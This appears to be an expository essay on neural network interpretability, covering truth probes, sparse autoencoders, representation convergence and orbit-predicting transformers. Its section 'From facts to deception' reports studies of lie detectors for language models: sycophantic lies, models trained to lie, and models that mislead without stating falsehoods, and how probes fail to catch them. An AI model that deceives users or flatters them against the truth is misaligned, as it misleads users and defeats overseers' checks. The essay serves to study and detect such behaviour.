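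A made-up case with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let s be 1 for statements about Europe and −1 for those about Asia, and let the model's activity be (t + s, s). Subtracting the second number from the first gives t, so logistic regression learns the direction (1, −1). The difference between the average activities for true and false statements is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to the activity for a false statement about Europe changes it from (0, 1) to (2, 1), which is the activity for a true statement about Europe. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (1, 0), which the probe would classify as true but which no statement produces.

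The last row of the table is a problem for the claim that θ represents truth. The direction from likely text classified true and false statements poorly, yet it often changed the model's answers strongly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Intervening on those statements can show that a direction influences the answer, but it can't cleanly separate truth from likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

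### Searching for truth without labels

Labels record what people think is true, which may differ from what a model treats as true. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid them with *contrast-consistent search*, which pairs each question with the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe gives each answer a probability of being right, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

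The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second rules out giving both answers a probability of one half.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can get zero loss on this objective. Let h be 1 if a question contains the letter k and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the probabilities is always 0. A probe for truth therefore can't get a lower loss than a probe for the letter k. As with k-means, which property the method finds depends on what is prominent in the data.

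Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can find a different feature from the one researchers are looking for. They gave a language model film reviews and used probes to try to recover whether each review was positive. The probes did well until the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes tended to find her opinion.

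This is not a direct objection to supervised truth probes. "Banana" does not predict whether a review is positive, so labels would steer a probe away from it. But labels would not steer a probe away from something that correlates with truth throughout the training data, such as Alice's opinion if she were usually right.

### From facts to deception

Later probes have handled negation better. *Truth is universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies. The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation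 may depend more on the language model than on the probe.

Transfer from facts to deception is harder. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in Llama 3.3 70B on each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and generally transferred well to the others, measured by the ranking score used for the pneumonia detectors, where guessing gives 0.5.

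The probes scored only about 0.55 on *sycophantic* lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also scored about 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should have ranked the examples backwards and scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should have scored near 1, so the result doesn't match either explanation.

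When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that the model has some directions that track truth generally and others that are specific to one domain, and that training on one domain fails to find the general ones. But a probe could also do well everywhere without any general feature for truth, by adding up separate features that each track honesty in one domain and stay near zero in the others. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

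They tested the directions by adding them to the activity of a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5 per cent, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. The effects were small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixes facts with sycophancy, which these questions did not involve. But accurate classification again did not guarantee the expected effect.

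Perfect transfer between topics doesn't prove that a probe detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the template all the lies shared, and proposes training on one format of deception and testing on another.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used a stricter comparison. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. With the character held constant, a probe can't succeed by recognising the role.

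A perfect detector of false statements would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without making any false statement.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only features that somebody has thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that searches for features without using labels. It rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This method relies on the *superposition hypothesis* that a network can represent more features than it has units, because each feature is a direction in the network's activity and only a few features are present at a time.

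Let x be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one point. The autoencoder first computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here f typically sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

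‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the penalty, is the sum of the strengths in z multiplied by a number λ that sets its weight. Suppose x is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Using the first two entries, each at strength 3, reproduces x with a penalty of 6λ. Using only the third, at a strength of about 4.2, also reproduces x but with a penalty of about 4.2λ, so training favours the description with one entry. A common variant, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied to a transformer trained on neural recordings, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

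Researchers have found entries that respond to recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. If the assayer photographed gold only in the morning, a single entry could represent both gold and morning light.

The dictionary also depends on the random weights that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. When they trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on activity from Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

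Agreement between dictionaries supports a feature, but the other 70 per cent could also be real. If a model had far more real features than a dictionary had room for, and each autoencoder found a random 30 per cent of them, two dictionaries would share about 30 per cent of their entries even though every entry was real.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A readable entry doesn't necessarily reflect anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, shows this by applying autoencoders to transformers with random weights. A random network still passes on information about its input, as ELMo's untrained counterpart did, so an entry can be easy to describe because it responds to a particular word in the text, even though the network has learned nothing.

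In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of the three closely matched only 3. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of strengths for each example, found 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth type found 43 per cent of them all, and the other three found only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

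The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with autoencoders that had random parts. In one of the random versions, every dictionary entry had to stay close to its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for how well another model could describe its entries, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. Another test checked whether changing certain entries could edit one fact without affecting others, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. On that test, the random version scored 0.73 and normal autoencoders scored 0.72.

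An entry that stays "close" to its starting direction can still move considerably. The rule required a cosine of at least 0.8 between the two, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the entries completely, some results were clearly worse. In one comparison the variance explained fell from 85 to 58 per cent, and scores for editing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But fixed random entries and learned entries both scored 0.70 on one test of whether a single entry could identify a concept, because with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

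Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. An autoencoder that clearly beat the random versions would provide better evidence. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), offer another defence in their title, which is that people should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. An unreliable dictionary can still be useful for suggesting patterns that nobody had considered, provided that researchers then test those patterns on new data without relying on the dictionary.

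### Separating a feature from its correlates

To test whether a feature represents a category or something correlated with it, researchers need examples where one is present without the other. For truth, one such correlate is how probable the text is, and negated statements can separate the two. Marks and Tegmark note that after "The city of Paris is not in", a LLaMA-2 model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false.

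| Statement | True | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no |

The first two rows can't distinguish a truth feature from a likelihood feature. With equal numbers from all four rows, a feature that tracks only likelihood, or only detects the word "not", is right half the time. Shuffling labels among states at the same position, or comparing answers from the same character, follows the same principle. But researchers have to know or guess the correlate first, and balancing one correlate doesn't remove the others.

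The same examples would make interventions more informative. Marks and Tegmark changed the activity only for plain statements about Spanish words, where adding either a truth direction or a likelihood direction should push the model towards answering "TRUE". With negated statements, adding a truth direction should make the model label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, while adding a likelihood direction should not. Researchers should also check that other answers stay the same, as in the test that changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but keeps its answer for the language as French, because a large enough change to a network's activity can disrupt almost anything the network does.

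A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may compute the feature without using it for that answer, or may hold the same information elsewhere. A successful intervention shows only that the network uses the direction. If the assayer changed the feature that tracks morning light, her program would change its answers about gold, even though that feature doesn't represent gold.

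Data from another source can expose correlates that nobody thought to balance. For lie detection, the new source should differ in the type of lie as well as the topic. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes this step in its plan for auditing language models, by scoring each probe on up to three types of lie it was not trained on.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies instilled by earlier training. Across 31 models, four kinds of detector got better at catching prompted lies as the models became more capable. On 13 models trained to lie, the detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 82 per cent with lies and honest answers weighted equally. But Cooney had used that reasoning to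 verify what the models believed, which gave this detector an advantage.

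## Whether networks arrive at the structure of the world

Probes and sparse autoencoders examine one network at a time, while comparing networks offers another kind of evidence. If networks trained separately on different data arrive at similar features, the quirks of any one sample can't easily explain the match, and the features may reflect the world that all the data came from. The match is weaker evidence if the networks share some other influence that could have produced it.

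### Shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make an ambitious version of this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different designs, purposes and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to the pictures and texts in the networks' data.

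Two networks have different units, so researchers can't compare their activity number by number. They can compare which examples have similar activity in each network. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others with the most similar activity in a vision network, and for its caption the ten others with the most similar activity in a language model. The score is the average overlap:

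score = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k = 10 nearest neighbours of item i in the two networks. If the sets share two neighbours, the item scores 0.2. Identical networks would score 1, and unrelated ones about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

The language models that predicted text best also matched the vision networks best. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on many visual tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied more. But the match between language and vision networks reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

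They give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations are good enough when a network must do many tasks. A program that only has to separate gold from pyrite can use colour or density, but one that must also predict the weight of any mineral grain from its size needs something like density. Second, if a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, while small ones learn different approximations. Third, they expect simplicity bias to push large networks towards the same simple solution out of the many that fit the data.

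Simplicity bias gives us reason to expect that networks will learn the same features, but not that those features will reflect the structure of the world. Shah and colleagues trained networks independently, and all of them learned the same simple feature, even when a more complicated one predicted the labels better.

Huh and colleagues also describe mathematically what the networks might converge to. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. In the best solution, the similarity between observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

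log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If cows and grass each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they actually appear together in 5 per cent, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5. When every scene has its own picture and its own caption, the ratio is the same for pictures and captions, so a vision network and a language model should arrive at the same similarities.

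Real captions leave things out, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no picture. The ratios also depend on which scenes people record. If photographers prefer cows on grass to cows on beaches, pictures and captions will both reflect that preference, and the networks will converge on it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what object the networks are converging to.

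### Correcting for chance and size

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular alternative to counting neighbours, compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between examples. CKA can be high for networks that have nothing in common. If each network outputs d random numbers for each of n examples, the standard linear version averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 examples, that is 0.5 for 1,024 numbers per example and 0.89 for 8,192. This happens because long lists of random numbers are all about equally unlike each other, so in both tables each example resembles only itself, and the two tables match.

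Real activity is less random, which lowers the chance score, but wider networks still have an advantage. Deeper ones do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 chances to match by luck.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, and each time found the best match over all pairs of layers. If τ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed, then

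corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more able, the networks agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

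That comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and uses them. To separate the two, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many links two networks shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with model size, but it weakened when shared links also had to have similar lengths.

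The tree is less global than it sounds, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These make up more than half of its links, so local agreement could account for much of the overlap. The tests of distance are also very strict at one end. At the middle of the three settings that You and colleagues illustrate, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a perfect match. Failure at that level doesn't rule out rough agreement on distances.

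### Larger collections

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the only other vehicle. Two networks can then agree because the set contains no closer match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding pictures and captions. In a large collection, a vision network might match the car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car.

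Their neighbour score for one vision network and one language model was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure does not make such a drop inevitable. When the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language was stable. The original experiment used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about 1 per cent, so it had measured broad similarity, as had Gröger and colleagues' "local" test.

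Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet pictures with captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all pairs of pictures by distance in each network and compared the rankings. Vision and language networks agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as vision networks agreed with each other. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

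The original trend, in which more able language models matched the vision network better, has also weakened. Among 55 language models, recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match the vision network better. The trend partly continued when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by text prediction and common sense. They did not scale up the vision and language networks together, so the two could still converge further, but these results support a shared coarse structure rather than a shared representation.

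### Agreement with a common cause

Suppose ten laboratories train networks to recognise gold, and all follow a manual that recommends photographing gold in the morning and pyrite in the afternoon. The ten networks may all rely on the light to tell the two apart. Even if the laboratories use different samples, the networks' agreement would be evidence only that the laboratories used the same manual.

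Vision and language models are similarly connected. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, often on the same websites, and the captions in these tests describe the pictures given to the vision networks. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected when internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry about methods, which is that researchers often want systems that resemble people and favour designs that suit the available chips.

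Agreement is therefore better evidence when the networks have less in common. Networks with different architectures shared the invisible features that Li and colleagues studied, but networks trained in different ways mostly did not. If pneumonia detectors trained independently at hospitals with different machines found the same feature, it would be less likely to come from the machines, though it could still be a shortcut like the chest tube.

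The similarity scores also describe whole layers, not individual features. If someone rotates all of a network's activity in the same way, every distance stays the same and so does the neighbour score, but each unit now responds to a different mixture. Two networks can thus agree perfectly on neighbours without sharing a single unit that responds to the same thing. (Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often disagree too.)

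### Summaries that any learner would need

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that some summaries of a system would be useful to almost any learner. This idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect learners to agree even if their methods differ. For example, someone predicting a thermometer's reading from measurements taken across the room needs to know the air temperature, but not the position of every molecule.

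*Natural Latents* (2025) turns the idea into conditions that a summary has to meet. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of a system. A summary Λ is an exact *natural latent* if

- X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known
- Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

The assayer could break each lump of ore in half and measure the halves separately. Suppose the halves share only their mineral. Once she knows the mineral, measuring one half won't help her predict the other, so the first condition holds. The second holds if she can identify the mineral from either half alone. She could do that by density but not by yellowness, because the yellowness scores of gold and pyrite overlap.

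Another learner may have a different summary, M, that also accounts for everything the two halves have in common. Given M, the halves are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Λ, Λ is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M fixes its value. M therefore contains the information about the mineral, whatever form M takes.

Some systems have no useful natural latent. For example, fathers' and sons' heights are correlated, but nobody can calculate a shared quantity exactly from either height alone. *Natural Latents* shows that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some constraint that always holds between them, such as "both halves are the same mineral". It adds that most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately.

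The theorem applies to learners that fully capture how the parts of a system depend on each other, which a network that only predicts a label may not do. The experiments on shared neighbours are at best an indirect test of the theorem, because they check neither condition. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a category from a shortcut. If the assayer photographs both halves of every gold lump in the morning and both halves of every pyrite lump in the afternoon, the light meets the conditions as well as the mineral does. A natural latent resembles a natural kind in that a few observations identify it and it explains why other observations go together, but it is natural only for the population the learners observe.

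### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that applies far beyond orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, using the next position in the sequence as the label for each one. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

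To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on small sets of new labels and examined how it extended them to other inputs. This method, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, tests how the network generalises, whereas an ordinary probe tests what someone can read from its activity. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. They created 100 sets of labels that depended only on these quantities. A network that used the quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

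They also taught the network to predict the force on each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Within one orbit only r changes, so a learner that used this law could work out every force from a single known one. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

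Next they used a larger set of simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network can't infer that mass from the orbit. This doesn't explain the failure, because Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, and the network still failed when they repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass. Their claim that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample is less certain. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that a formula search returns wrong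 formulas when the data are noisy enough, and poor predictions are a kind of noise. The safer conclusion is that the network did not use Newton's law.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received ten known forces out of 450 for each of five solar systems. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and no model's predictions gave the right law.

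One such network, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues gave it new labels that depended on the board, it was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. It had apparently learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, and this was still useful for another task. After further training, it could tell which player had more pieces with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network that had never learned the game.

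### A reply from the same solar system

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which positions were close together, which it did only roughly. A linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to accurately calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

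In simpler experiments with waves, they found that the error in this map shrank with more data and grew with more bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins (V) multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the amount of training data (D) only divides it by about 2.2.

The obvious remedy is to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well because small errors build up when a network predicts one position after another. Liu and colleagues added noise to the positions during training, which made the network more tolerant of its own errors. They report that it then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces.

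The physics explains why the restriction matters. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while a network given a long history can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and training on the labels did not favor computing forces over fitting ellipses.

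So transformers can learn Newtonian forces from orbits, and the original failure was not a limit of the architecture. But Liu and colleagues already knew the answer when they chose the restriction that led the model to it. They did not build in the law itself, only the very general assumption that the near future depends on the recent past. That assumption did not come from the data, and it would be wrong for a process with a long memory.

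### One picture from two networks

The orbit network predicted well but failed on new tasks. Two networks can even give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. There are only as many possible inputs as pixels, so the researchers can observe the network on all of them and draw each unit's activity as a picture.

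Kumar and colleagues took some of their networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. The networks that drew the pictures changed at random and grew over many generations. One of them drew a skull. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and its units produced very different intermediate pictures.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured if it represents one concept in several separate pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network can draw a symmetrical face by computing exp(−x²), where x is the horizontal distance from the middle. This value is the same on the left and the right, so anything built from it is symmetrical. A fractured network might instead draw the two halves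 separately until they match. The pictures would be identical, but changing one weight in the fractured network could alter one eye and not the other. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the changes affected one meaningful aspect of the picture much more often in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

No held-out test can distinguish two such networks, because their outputs never differ. Their difference in organisation matters when someone trains them further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the evolved kind of organisation to keeping old abilities while learning new ones. It also argues that ordinary training is unlikely to find this organisation, since few of the networks that solve a problem have it.

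The comparison favours the evolved networks in one respect, because visitors chose the skull after an evolved network had already drawn it, whereas gradient descent had to reproduce a finished picture. This fits Kumar and colleagues' suspicion that training towards a single fixed target causes the fracture. They don't claim that all gradient descent has this effect, and they acknowledge that Picbreeder is a toy domain. They hypothesise, but have not shown, that large language models are fractured to the same degree.

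Some evidence points the other way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data produced by several independent parts. If ten parts each need three numbers to describe, a joint description needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 dimensions, but separate descriptions need only 10 × 2 = 20. The paper argues that transformers learn the separate descriptions, with each part in its own set of directions. This shows that gradient descent does not always entangle what could stay separate, though the paper is not a direct reply to Kumar and colleagues, and real categories are rarely so independent.

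*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that some networks find a simple structure that works across their whole domain, while a language model may use unrelated mechanisms for different tasks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) argues that researchers mostly describe representations without judging how good they are. It proposes adding an autoencoder during training and counting its errors towards the loss, to push the original network towards the regular patterns found in Picbreeder.
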